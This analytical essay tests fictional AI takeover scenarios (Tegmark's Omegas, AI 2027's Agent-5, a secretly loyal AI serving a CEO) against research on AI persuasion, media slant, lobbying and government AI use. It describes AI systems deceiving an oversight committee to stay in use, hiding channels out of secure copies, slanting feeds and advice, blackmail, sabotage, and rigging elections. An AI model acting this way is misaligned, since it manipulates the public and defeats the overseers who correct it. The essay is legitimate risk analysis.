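It makes sense for the Omegas to give each camp its own channel, because a single neutral channel would miss many of the people they most want to calm down. Peterson and Kagalwala found in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* that American partisans dislike the other side's news outlets but rarely encounter them, and judge them by inaccurate stereotypes. In one set of experiments with partisan television, viewers with strongly partisan habits changed their views little, and mostly in response to channels already on their side.

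### Feeds and filters

In the AI Futures Project's CEO scenario, a superintelligence called Agent-5 secretly serves OpenBrain's chief executive and sways public opinion without news channels. By late 2028, it runs the ranking programs of most social media sites or writes their code. It gives favourable stories about him slightly more reach and unfavourable ones slightly less. It also writes his speeches and tells him what to post. It does the same for anyone ambitious who asks, but does it better for him and his allies, and subtly sabotages his rivals at important moments. People come to see him as uniquely competent, and a politician close to him wins the 2028 presidential election.

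A slanted feed is harder to detect than a slanted broadcast because anyone can record a broadcast, while each user sees a different feed and can't tell which stories are missing from it. Clumsy slanting is still easy to notice. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the ranking score of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000 after one of his posts about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than President Biden's. Users noticed at once because Musk's posts filled their feeds.

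In the video game *Metal Gear Solid 2* (2001), an AI called GW controls information for what it considers society's good. The player controls Raiden, an agent sent to rescue hostages from an offshore plant. One of them, the American president, tells him that the country's democracy is a show put on by a secret organisation called the Patriots. The plant hides a fortress that houses GW. Raiden later learns that GW has been impersonating his commanding officer and advising him by radio throughout the mission.

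Near the end of the game, an AI speaking in the voices of Raiden's commander and girlfriend explains that trivia and convenient half-truths are drowning out everything worth knowing, so the Patriots plan to filter what people see and pass on. In the dialogue reprinted in GamesRadar's *How Metal Gear Solid manipulated its players*, it denies that this is censorship and says the aim is "not to control content, but to create context." The Omegas could say the same about their documentaries. But the AI uses a threat to make Raiden kill the terrorists' leader, telling him that his girlfriend and another agent's child will die if he refuses.

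The epilogue leaves open who is in charge. Raiden's allies obtain a list of the Patriots' twelve leaders and find that all of them have been dead for about a hundred years. According to GamesRadar, later games reveal that the Patriots began as a group of people and became a network of machines.

### Changing a mind in one conversation

These stories combine three claims that need separate evidence: that AI can change someone's mind in a conversation, that hidden slant changes opinions over time, and that these effects add up to political control. Researchers have firmly established the first.

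Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved people further than any group of humans did:

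| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

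The AI won mainly by volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent two days practising against it. Persuasion was also more closely correlated with the number of factual claims in a conversation than with the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when the other side was making things up. Telling the truth therefore helps the Omegas avoid exposure more than it helps them persuade people.

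*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier and even larger set of experiments by members of the same group, tested 19 AI models with nearly 77,000 participants. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, puts the typical shift in opinion at about 10 points, 41 to 52% more than a fixed written message achieved. Models that used more facts were more persuasive, but tailoring the argument to the person made little difference. The advantage of conversation and the small effect of tailoring both make the Omegas' success somewhat less plausible, because their films and broadcasts can't respond to viewers and their courses depend on tailoring.

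Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven AI models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Opinions of candidates seem harder to change than opinions of policies. In an experiment run before the 2024 American election and reported by PsyPost, talking with an AI for about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale.

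Most of the effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on a new decision to donate.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found, in an experiment with 1,500 people, that a chatbot was less persuasive when a notice disclosed that it was trying to persuade them. In earlier research, labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. On this evidence, the Omegas have more reason to hide that their channels have an agenda than to hide that a machine writes the scripts.

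### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or sinus treatment. This was too obvious to stay hidden, but a subtler change to a chatbot's instructions might go unnoticed.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested such a change on 3,160 American voters. They built a chatbot with web search and a phone app, and paid people to use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that argued against their own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used the ordinary version. At the end, some of those who had used the ordinary version had one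 conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved it by 1 point, and the true effect could be zero. On a broader three-question scale, the hidden effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

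The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. The researchers had chosen the topic because it touches on jobs, money and AI, but after five weeks only a third of the people with the slanted chatbot had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but by the end 40% had still never seen it mentioned. It came up in an average of two or three conversations per person, and the sentences naming it typically totaled 54 words per conversation. That makes perhaps 100 to 160 words in eight weeks, compared with 212 in the single open conversation.

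The experiment is therefore better evidence that a chatbot gets few chances to slip politics into a conversation than that heavy exposure to slant has no effect. But more exposure didn't seem to make the argument more persuasive. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard it more than twice as often as those whose conversations offered the fewest, and their opinions shifted no more.

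A smaller test in the same study more closely resembles a slanted news channel. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and instructed some copies to speak more positively about the topic than other copies did. Opinions shifted roughly half as much as in the open conversation about basic income, and about 60% of that shift remained three weeks later. People who turn on the news have already chosen to hear about politics, so the Omegas don't have to wait for a chance to bring it up.

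Users who had the slanted chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that slanted its chatbot more heavily would probably lose more customers. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect a slant by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers.

### Slanted television

Television owners have slanted the news for decades. Economists have good estimates of the effect on voting because Fox News, the conservative American channel, reached some towns before others. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox than in towns without it. Fox convinced 3 to 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how the audience is measured.

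Later research used the fact that people watch a channel more when it has a low number on their cable system. Microeconomic Insights' *Bias in cable news* reports that each extra minute of Fox per week, averaged over everyone in an area, raised the Republican presidential vote there by about 0.15 points. Average viewing was around 40 minutes a week, which would have added 6 points if every minute had the same effect, but the first few minutes may well matter more than the fortieth.

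In September 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* says 304 of the 763 viewers in the experiment were paid $15 an hour to switch and watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. According to CJR (2022), 92% of the participants called themselves Republicans. PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* reports that the viewers who switched learned a good deal about the topics CNN covered and took more moderate positions on them. Many changed their minds on subjects including Covid and postal voting, according to TheWrap's *Researchers Paid Fox News Viewers to Watch CNN*.

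Broockman and Kalla trace this to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a channel reports the facts that suit its side and leaves out the rest. This is the Omegas' slogan in practice, and it changed committed partisans' views within a month. But the viewers would not have watched CNN without being paid. PolitiFact reports that Broockman sees this reluctance to try other channels as one source of partisan media's power. The Omegas avoid this problem by owning the channel viewers already like.

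Owners can also change a channel's coverage after buying it without losing many viewers. Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain studied local television stations that Sinclair, a large American broadcaster, bought in 2017. Compared with other stations in the same cities, the Sinclair stations covered more national and less local politics and moved to the right, and their audiences shrank only slightly. In 2018, the website Deadspin put together a video of dozens of Sinclair presenters reading the same script about fake news, and millions of people watched it. The Omegas could avoid identical scripts, but their channels all drift in the same direction at the same time. Political commentators in Tegmark's story notice a push towards the centre but don't find out that the channels have one owner.

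The Omegas' entertainment may matter as much as their news. Silvio Berlusconi's channels showed mostly light entertainment in the 1980s and reached some Italian towns years before others. Ruben Durante and colleagues found that towns that received the channels early gave his party about 1 percentage point more of the vote when he first ran in 1994, and the difference lasted through several elections.

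In Tegmark's story, popular series also feature likeable characters from enemy nations. Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested something similar in Rwanda after the genocide, with a radio soap opera about two communities in conflict. After a year, listeners had changed their ideas of how people in their community should behave and, to some extent, their own behaviour, but their personal beliefs had hardly changed. Those changes might be enough for a plan that aims to defuse conflicts.

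People have slanted the news for years at a time while hiding their purpose. AI could do this more cheaply and in more languages, but nobody has yet shown an AI running such a campaign.

### Reordering a feed

There is less evidence that social media changes opinions. For three months around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to show some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of ranked by an algorithm. These users saw quite different content and spent less time on the sites, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

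In 2024 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of about 1,250 users of X (formerly Twitter) by content, without the company's help. Some users saw fewer posts hostile to the other political party and some saw more. After ten days, those who saw fewer felt warmer towards that party and those who saw more felt colder, by about two points on a 100-point scale.

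Agent-5 makes people admire one particular man, which neither experiment tried to do. The shift on X was small, but it came from ten days on a single site. Agent-5 would also write many of the speeches and posts that the feeds rank, an advantage neither team had.

### From opinions to election results

Suppose an election is tied at 50 to 50 and 1% of all voters switch sides. The result becomes 51 to 49, so the margin moves by 2 points, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other:

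change in margin = 2 × share of voters who switch

Changing opinion through media can decide a close race. In 2024 Donald Trump won Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania by less than 2 points each. If 1% of the voters in those states had switched from him to Kamala Harris, she would have won the presidency. But the Omegas' favoured parties win by landslides in one country after another. A shift from a tie to 60–40 requires 10% of voters to switch to the same side.

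Repeating a weak effect doesn't necessarily make it strong. Suppose a hidden campaign gains 1 point every eight weeks and its effects fade as fast as those of the AI conversations did. At a constant rate, about 70% of the effect would survive each eight-week period. The gains then level off at

1 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 points

The margin would move by less than 7 points, however long the campaign lasted. If part of the effect never faded, the total would keep growing slowly. If 14% were permanent, which is roughly the share of the AI's effect that remained at the last check, it would add about 0.9 points a year. These estimates generously assume that the gains add up, but the weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues showed no sign of a growing effect.

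| Source of the shift | Change in vote share | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News by 2000, in towns that carried it | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| Eight weeks of hidden argument by a chatbot | 1 | 2 |
| The same, repeated for years with fading | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Fox News at 40 minutes a week | 6 | 12 |
| From a tie to 60–40 | 10 | 20 |

The estimate for 40 minutes of Fox is the most favourable to Tegmark. At 0.15 points a minute, a 10-point shift would take about 67 minutes of average viewing a week, or under ten minutes a day. The world's most trusted news service could certainly attract that much viewing, but the effect probably would not keep growing in proportion to viewing time. Fox's audience roughly doubled between 2000 and 2008, yet the Democrats won the 2008 presidential election by 7 points. They were helped by media of their own, an economic crisis and an unpopular Republican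 president. The Omegas own both camps' channels, so no large news network would be arguing against them.

The Omegas could afford to persuade voters on a large scale. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of both reaching and convincing voters. Simon gives their estimate as $48 to $75 per voter persuaded by chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. About 155 million Americans voted in 2024. Persuading a tenth of them by chatbot would cost between $740 million and $1.2 billion, or 7 to 12 days of the Omegas' film revenue. The price per voter would presumably rise after the easiest voters had switched.

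Real campaigns struggle to get voters to listen. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used AI to hold text conversations with voters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Even if these conversations had matched the 21-point effect of the one about basic income, they would have won over less than 0.4% of the targeted voters.

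Tadepalli also notes that Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, which totaled at least $187 million, and that polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. Foreign influence operations have also had trouble finding an audience. OpenAI's first report on the subject, in 2024, described five operations, none of which got beyond the second level of a six-level scale of impact. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

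The Omegas deal with this problem by spending two years and a fortune on getting people to watch before they try to persuade them, whereas a campaign or a foreign agency starts with no audience a few months before an election. Agent-5 doesn't have to build an audience, since billions of people already use social media.

In the CEO scenario, persuasion also has much less to achieve. The CEO needs his ally to win one American election, which could well be close, and a shift of 1 or 2 points might decide it. He has little time, though, because Agent-5 spreads through the economy only in late 2028 and the election is that November. The *AI 2027* race ending relies on winning over officials who are already in office, and it does not assume that an AI's persuasion is irresistible.

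### Persuasion backed by better lives

In Tegmark's defence, no experiment closely resembles the Omegas' campaign, which runs for years on every kind of channel and reaches children at school. The Omegas can also point to real improvements. Companies they control sell cheap energy and new medicines, and spend much of their profit on schools, clinics and jobs for the people they have put out of work. Polls repeatedly show that most voters think their lives are getting better.

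Voters do reward improvements like these. Uruguay began paying a monthly grant to poor families in 2005. Marco Manacorda and colleagues compared families just below and just above the eligibility cut-off, and found that those who received the grant were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favour the government. If the Omegas' projects had a similar effect on half of all voters, they would add about 6 points. With another 6 points from television, the total would be 12, enough to turn an even race into a landslide with a 24-point margin. This estimate is crude, because approving of a government isn't the same as voting for it and the two effects may overlap, but it makes Tegmark's elections look possible. Persuasion without the improvements would probably fall well short of a landslide.

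Tegmark notes that before Prometheus the poorest half of humanity earned only about 4% of the world's income, so even a modest share of the companies' profits can transform their lives. Doubling that income would cost another 4%, or about $3 trillion a year when the book came out. The film business earns about 1% of that amount, so the plan can't work on this scale until the Omegas' other companies control a large part of the world economy. The Omegas also need voters to credit the right people, so they make local politicians who support the projects look good, while their channels portray the old industries as dinosaurs begging for subsidies.

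Tegmark admits that some people become worse off. Share prices keep falling because the Omegas' own companies are mostly not publicly traded, and this threatens ordinary people's pensions. Older people vote more than the young in most democracies, and they would notice that their savings had shrunk even if the news didn't report it. An opposition party could win many of them over by promising to protect pensions, even with every large broadcaster against it. The Omegas could prevent this by topping up the pensions, which they could surely afford by then, but Tegmark doesn't mention this.

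## Gaining influence over politicians and governments

A secret ruler gains little from popularity with voters unless it leads to control over the people in office. The stories describe three ways to gain that control. Tegmark's Omegas choose the candidates and then make governments matter less. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 becomes an adviser to people who already hold office. In the CEO scenario, the president's whole government consults an AI that secretly serves another man.

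### The Omegas' slogans, candidates and Alliance

While the Omegas use their channels to influence public opinion, support grows around the world for a programme of seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts in government social services, cuts in military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. The programme mixes ideas from left and right, but in the text that Nautilus printed, its single hidden purpose is to weaken everyone who held power before. The five slogans from tax cuts to open borders leave states with less money and fewer decisions to make. Socially responsible companies then take over the services that states give up. Democracy helps because the Omegas have more influence over who wins an election than over who runs a dictatorship.

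The programme also divides its opponents. The right can hardly campaign against tax cuts, even though they mostly help the new companies that are ruining its traditional backers. The left dislikes free trade and cuts to services but likes smaller armies and less poverty. Parties that adopt the slogans call themselves the centre and win by landslides. Almost nobody realises that Prometheus picked their candidates. Local politicians also get generous donations.

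Something similar happened openly in France. Emmanuel Macron founded a centrist party in April 2016 and won the presidency in May 2017. A month later, his party and its ally won 350 of the 577 seats in the National Assembly. A party committee had chosen the candidates from about 19,000 applicants, and about half of the first candidates it announced had never held elected office. A small group can therefore fill a parliament with people few voters have heard of. But Macron lost his majority in 2022, and the Omegas need lasting victories in one country after another. National parliaments have about 44,000 members worldwide, so Prometheus would have to find more than 20,000 suitable people to give its parties a majority everywhere.

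These candidates don't know whom they serve, so the Omegas can't give them orders and have to choose people who already share their goals. This should work for the seven slogans, because the candidates campaign on them, but it works less well for decisions that nobody foresaw before the election.

Tegmark gets around this by making officeholders less important. The Omegas' companies set up the Humanitarian Alliance, supposedly to coordinate their community projects. It pays people to work on its projects instead of giving them cash outright, and the movement for a universal basic income collapses because the companies already provide much the same thing. Many people become more loyal to the Alliance than to their own government. Its budget grows far larger than those of all governments combined. Carefully planned coups or uprisings overthrow the few dictators who refuse to be bought.

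That budget is hard to reach. Governments spend more than a third of the world's output. Even if tax cuts halved that share to about 18%, the Alliance would need more than $14 trillion a year to match them with world output at its 2017 level. That is about 400 times what the film business takes in. The consultancy McKinsey put the operating profits of all the world's companies in 2013 at only about $7.2 trillion. The Alliance can outspend governments only after the Omegas' inventions have made the world economy much larger, and until then the Omegas depend on the politicians they helped to elect.

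An organisation can also outspend a government without ruling the country. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, foreign aid came to about four times the government's own revenue, and most of it bypassed the government. Aid organisations ran many of the schools and clinics. This weakened the Haitian state, as Tegmark would expect, but the aid organisations never governed Haiti. Foreign governments did have political influence there, and in 2011 they openly pressed Haiti, through diplomats, to change which candidates reached the final round of its presidential election. The Alliance would still need each country's police and courts to protect its property, so it can supplement friendly politicians but can't replace them.

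### Changing the count

An AI that can't win over enough voters might falsify the election result. In "Prophets", a 2014 episode of *Person of Interest*, an AI called Samaritan, the rival of Harold Finch's Machine, rigs the election for governor of New York. Simon Lee, a pollster with a perfect record, can't believe he got the race wrong and starts looking for fraud, which puts his life in danger. Finch saves him by convincing him that his figures were wrong.

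The real New York would be a difficult place to do this. Voters there mark paper ballots, and state law requires officials to check the paper by hand for at least 3% of voting machines. If Samaritan falsified the count on k machines, the chance that officials would check at least one of them is about

1 − 0.97^k

This comes to 50% for 23 machines and 95% for 100. To avoid detection, Samaritan would have to change the paper records too, or control which machines the officials draw. A pollster's surprise is much weaker evidence, since pollsters are often wrong.

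In the notes to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project mentions faked elections as one way a power grab could end, leaving a superficial democracy in place. The project adds that an AI might manage public opinion so well that it wouldn't need to fake elections. A false count leaves evidence, so an AI that wanted to stay hidden would probably prefer persuasion wherever a race was close enough for persuasion to decide it.

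### Everybody's adviser

Agent-5 gains influence without elections, starting in November 2027 with OpenBrain's oversight committee, which had voted to keep its predecessor in use. Using the company's internal messages, it works out what evidence would make the committee stop and what evidence would make the committee trust it more, then makes sure that only the second kind appears. It produces polished prototypes of what it could do with more freedom, from running power plants to defeating China in the arms race.

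China is three months behind and offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that America should not stop when it is winning, and he agrees.

In December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. Those who handle secrets use separate copies on specially protected computers, but Agent-5 has built in hidden ways for these copies to pass on anything useful. Officials find it better than any employee they have ever had, and losing it would be like losing their laptop and their best friend at once. Those who refuse to use it fall behind rivals who do.

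Agent-5 uses this position to slant its advice, for instance by playing down the case for actions that would hurt its interests. It also trades favours, telling one official what a senator wants and suggesting they work together. It could perhaps seize power openly, but people might still be able to switch it off, so it nearly always keeps to the rules. It might blackmail a stubborn official, but only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out. In 2028 it convinces American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. The generals overcome their reluctance to let weapons act without human approval.

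The argument from the race with China is the most believable part of this, because officials already make it without an AI's help. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy that treats moving too slowly on AI as a greater risk than moving imperfectly. But The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* notes that the budget did not follow the strategy, so officials can accept the argument for speed without providing the money.

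### How far slanted advice moves a decision

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that resembles Agent-5's method on a very small scale. The researchers asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to play the mayor of a city and divide leftover funds among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Each participant sent a first plan to a chatbot, discussed it, and then submitted a final plan. The researchers had secretly instructed some copies of the chatbot to lean liberal and others to lean conservative.

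Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot moved 8.4% of the money out of education and welfare, while Republicans who talked to the liberal one moved the same share into them. Nearly half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion. Noticing the slant did not protect people from it. Participants who said they knew more about AI shifted somewhat less, but the link was weak.

The participants had no voters to answer to and no staff to warn them, which probably made them easier to sway than a real mayor. But the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a 2022 model far weaker than anything an official would use now. Experience in office might not make politicians much harder to sway. In 2018 Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues gave politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel a series of decision problems, and found them at least as prone to common errors as ordinary citizens. The politicians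 were more inclined than the citizens to stick with an existing policy and with a failing project. A committee of such politicians would find it easy to keep using an AI it had already approved.

### Whether a typical lobbyist could do it

The AI Futures Project describes Agent-5's methods as "ordinary corporate politics and ordinary lobbying," but done very well. It says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 had no more political skill than a typical corporate lobbyist.

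In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed a random sample of 98 issues in Washington for four years and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Leech and Pfaff note that the richest groups were usually not the most likely to win. A Cato Institute review adds that money did at least get groups into the policy debate, while the concerns of the poor never reached Congress's agenda.

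The Progressive Policy Institute reads the same figure more favourably, because opposing sides in Washington often block each other for years, which makes succeeding 40% of the time impressive. When policy does change, it tends to favour whoever has prepared longest. This happened to AI companies in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had supported such a ban. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

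Since so little changes, it matters a great deal whether a lobbyist wants to change policy or keep it as it is. Agent-5 wants both at different times:

| Agent-5's aim | Effect on policy | Who resists |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in use after the committee's vote | Keeps it | OpenBrain's safety researchers |
| No treaty to pause AI | Keeps it | China and most of the American public |
| More freedom to act | Changes it | Hardly anyone with a vote |
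| Release to the public | Changes it | AI safety groups |
| Factory zones free of normal rules | Changes it | Hardly anyone |
| Weapons that act without human approval | Changes it | Generals, at first |

A typical lobbyist could plausibly achieve the first two changes. If each of the four had an independent 40% chance, all four would happen about 3% of the time (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026). This estimate is too low, because success with one change would help with the next, and Agent-5 faces weak opposition. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues point out that businesses can get their way when nobody opposes them, or when their opponents can't contest every issue. Washington had about 13,000 registered lobbyists in 2024. Agent-5 runs as 400,000 copies with a shared memory, about 30 for each lobbyist, so it could work on every issue at once.

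Money alone wouldn't give an AI a political advantage, because rich opponents can spend too. The Omegas' films would earn about $4.4 billion in 44 days, as much as organisations spent on federal lobbying in 2024. But Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that the two sides' spending cancels out, while a small group of well-established organisations still affects which policies pass. If so, Agent-5 benefits most from its position inside the government's most important project.

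Lobbyists also have to get a meeting before they can persuade anyone. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016), by the political scientists who ran the Fox News experiment, measured how much donations help with this. The researchers worked with a liberal campaign group that was asking Congress to ban a chemical. The group emailed 191 congressional offices to request meetings with about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The emails described the members as either "local constituents" or "local campaign donors", with the description assigned at random.

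Only 2.4% of offices offered constituents a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 12.5% for donors. Senior staff of any kind were available to 5.5% of constituent groups and 18.8% of donor groups. Donors got more access even though the emails did not say they had given to that particular politician. The results support Tegmark's assumption that donations help people get meetings, but about seven in eight donor groups still met neither the member nor the chief of staff. The experiment provides little evidence about what access achieves, since only nine members backed the bill during the study, with equal shares in both groups.

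Agent-5 doesn't have to ask for meetings, because officials choose to talk to it for hours a day to get better help than anyone they could hire would give them. The AI Futures Project is therefore right that its plot doesn't require Agent-5 to be exceptionally persuasive, as long as Agent-5 keeps its other abilities. An AI with only a typical lobbyist's abilities would have to compete with 13,000 other lobbyists for a half-hour meeting with a staff member.

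### A power behind the presidency

In the AI Futures Project's story, OpenBrain's chief executive already has access to officials, but he needs to make the company's AI secretly loyal to him before the government reins him in. Some of the company's security systems are an obstacle. Chinese spies were recently discovered at the company, so he pretends to be running a confidential investigation into insiders, and a few compliant employees give him the system access he lacks.

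By the time the government's oversight committee takes away his special privileges, the AI is already his. Several committee members consider taking more power for themselves, but the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. It then helps convince the government that America needs a single AI project to stay ahead of China. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry for national security, to give the rival companies' computers to OpenBrain. The rivals' chief executives think they have received a share of power in return.

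After his ally wins the 2028 election, the CEO becomes a special adviser and replaces the President's other advisers with his own people one at a time. Chinese diplomats settle matters with him before the two presidents hold a ceremonial meeting. He resolves a crisis that the President has handled badly, and he persuades Congress to back down after it passes a disastrous law. People joke about his power at first and later accept it.

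Hidden advisers have ruled this way before. During the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos, officially just an adviser to Peru's intelligence service, ran much of the country from behind President Alberto Fujimori. He kept detailed records of his bribes, which the economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido analysed in 2004. He typically paid the owner of a television channel about a hundred times as much as a politician, and one channel received five times as much as all the opposition politicians combined. Montesinos evidently feared independent television more than parliament, which suggests that it is sensible for the Omegas to secure the media first. In September 2000, a cable channel he had not bought showed a video of him paying a congressman, and Fujimori lost office about two months later.

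Advisers also depend on the person they advise. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 American election and then led the new administration's drive to cut costs. He had money, fame and his own social network, but he left at the end of May 2025, and within a week he and President Trump were insulting each other in public.

Unlike Musk, the CEO has an AI loyal to him that the President, the Pentagon and his own rivals all consult. A president who wanted to dismiss him would probably ask that AI how to do it. Their reliance on it matters much more than his title or popularity, so his route to power depends on the same condition as Agent-5's.

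### Officials who already use AI

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and promised that putting it in charge of public contracts would end corruption in them. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so a human still held the legal power. In December 2025 a court put the head and deputy head of the state agency that had built Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging contracts. Whatever the outcome, the case points to a weakness in the plan, since the people who control an AI system can still corrupt its decisions.

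Other leaders use AI more quietly. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT records of Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, who had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, who commanded American soldiers in South Korea, told reporters he was using a chatbot to improve his decision-making.

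Government institutions have also started adopting AI. The US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024, but in September 2025 it began offering Copilot to as many as 6,000 of them. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for a dollar. That December the Pentagon gave about three million soldiers and staff access to Google's Gemini through a new site.

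AI can also influence politicians who never use it. In an experiment published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner emailed American state legislators more than 30,000 letters, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model. Legislators answered GPT-3's letters almost as often as the students', and the response rates differed by less than two percentage points. An AI could therefore fake public pressure on officials, though officials who found out might stop believing letters altogether.

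None of these cases shows an AI steering a government for its own ends or its owner's. People in high office ask AI for advice, so the first part of Agent-5's method has the top grade of evidence. Only humans have secretly slanted advice to officials to gain power over a government.

### Whether governments are too slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against a rapid takeover of this sort in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change society as electricity did, deeply but over decades. In a set of slides with the same title, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: invention of a method, development of products, early use, and adaptation by whole organisations. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a better model speeds up invention but not the work of changing laws or retraining ministry staff.

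Their essay found that organisations making serious decisions about people, such as who gets bail, still mostly used decades-old statistical methods. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. They also distinguish access to AI from use of it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day.

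If they are right, a government would take years to let one AI advise everybody, and in the meantime officials would still have staff, agencies, courts and opponents that could contradict the AI.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals have been slow to buy AI systems, but in one survey 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Nobody had to approve this, because consulting a chatbot is much like consulting a colleague. The reply also cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The reply argues that only three groups have to adopt AI quickly for the scenario to work: AI companies, the military, and politicians with their staff.

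Narayanan and Kapoor think such surveys mislead because they count a doctor who uses AI to type up dictated notes as a user. About 12% of doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI for second opinions on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The figure for government employees has the same problem, since it includes those who ask a chatbot to correct their grammar.

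Events since then have supported the AI Futures Project's view on access. The House went from a ban to a large trial in 18 months. *AI 2027* put the Pentagon's big contracts with AI companies in late 2026, but the Pentagon awarded them in July 2025, for up to $800 million in total. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not clearly beat trained humans at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since matched professional forecasters, and it persuaded people to give away more of a small bonus than professional canvassers did.

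Slow adoption has been easier to see inside organisations. Britain gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, and they reported saving 26 minutes a day, but the business ministry's own trial found no clear evidence that people had become more productive. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that purchasing rules and a shortage of computers cleared for secret data delay or stop AI projects. *AI 2027* has Agent-5 running on such computers within about a month of its creation, which looks much too fast for the American government of 2026.

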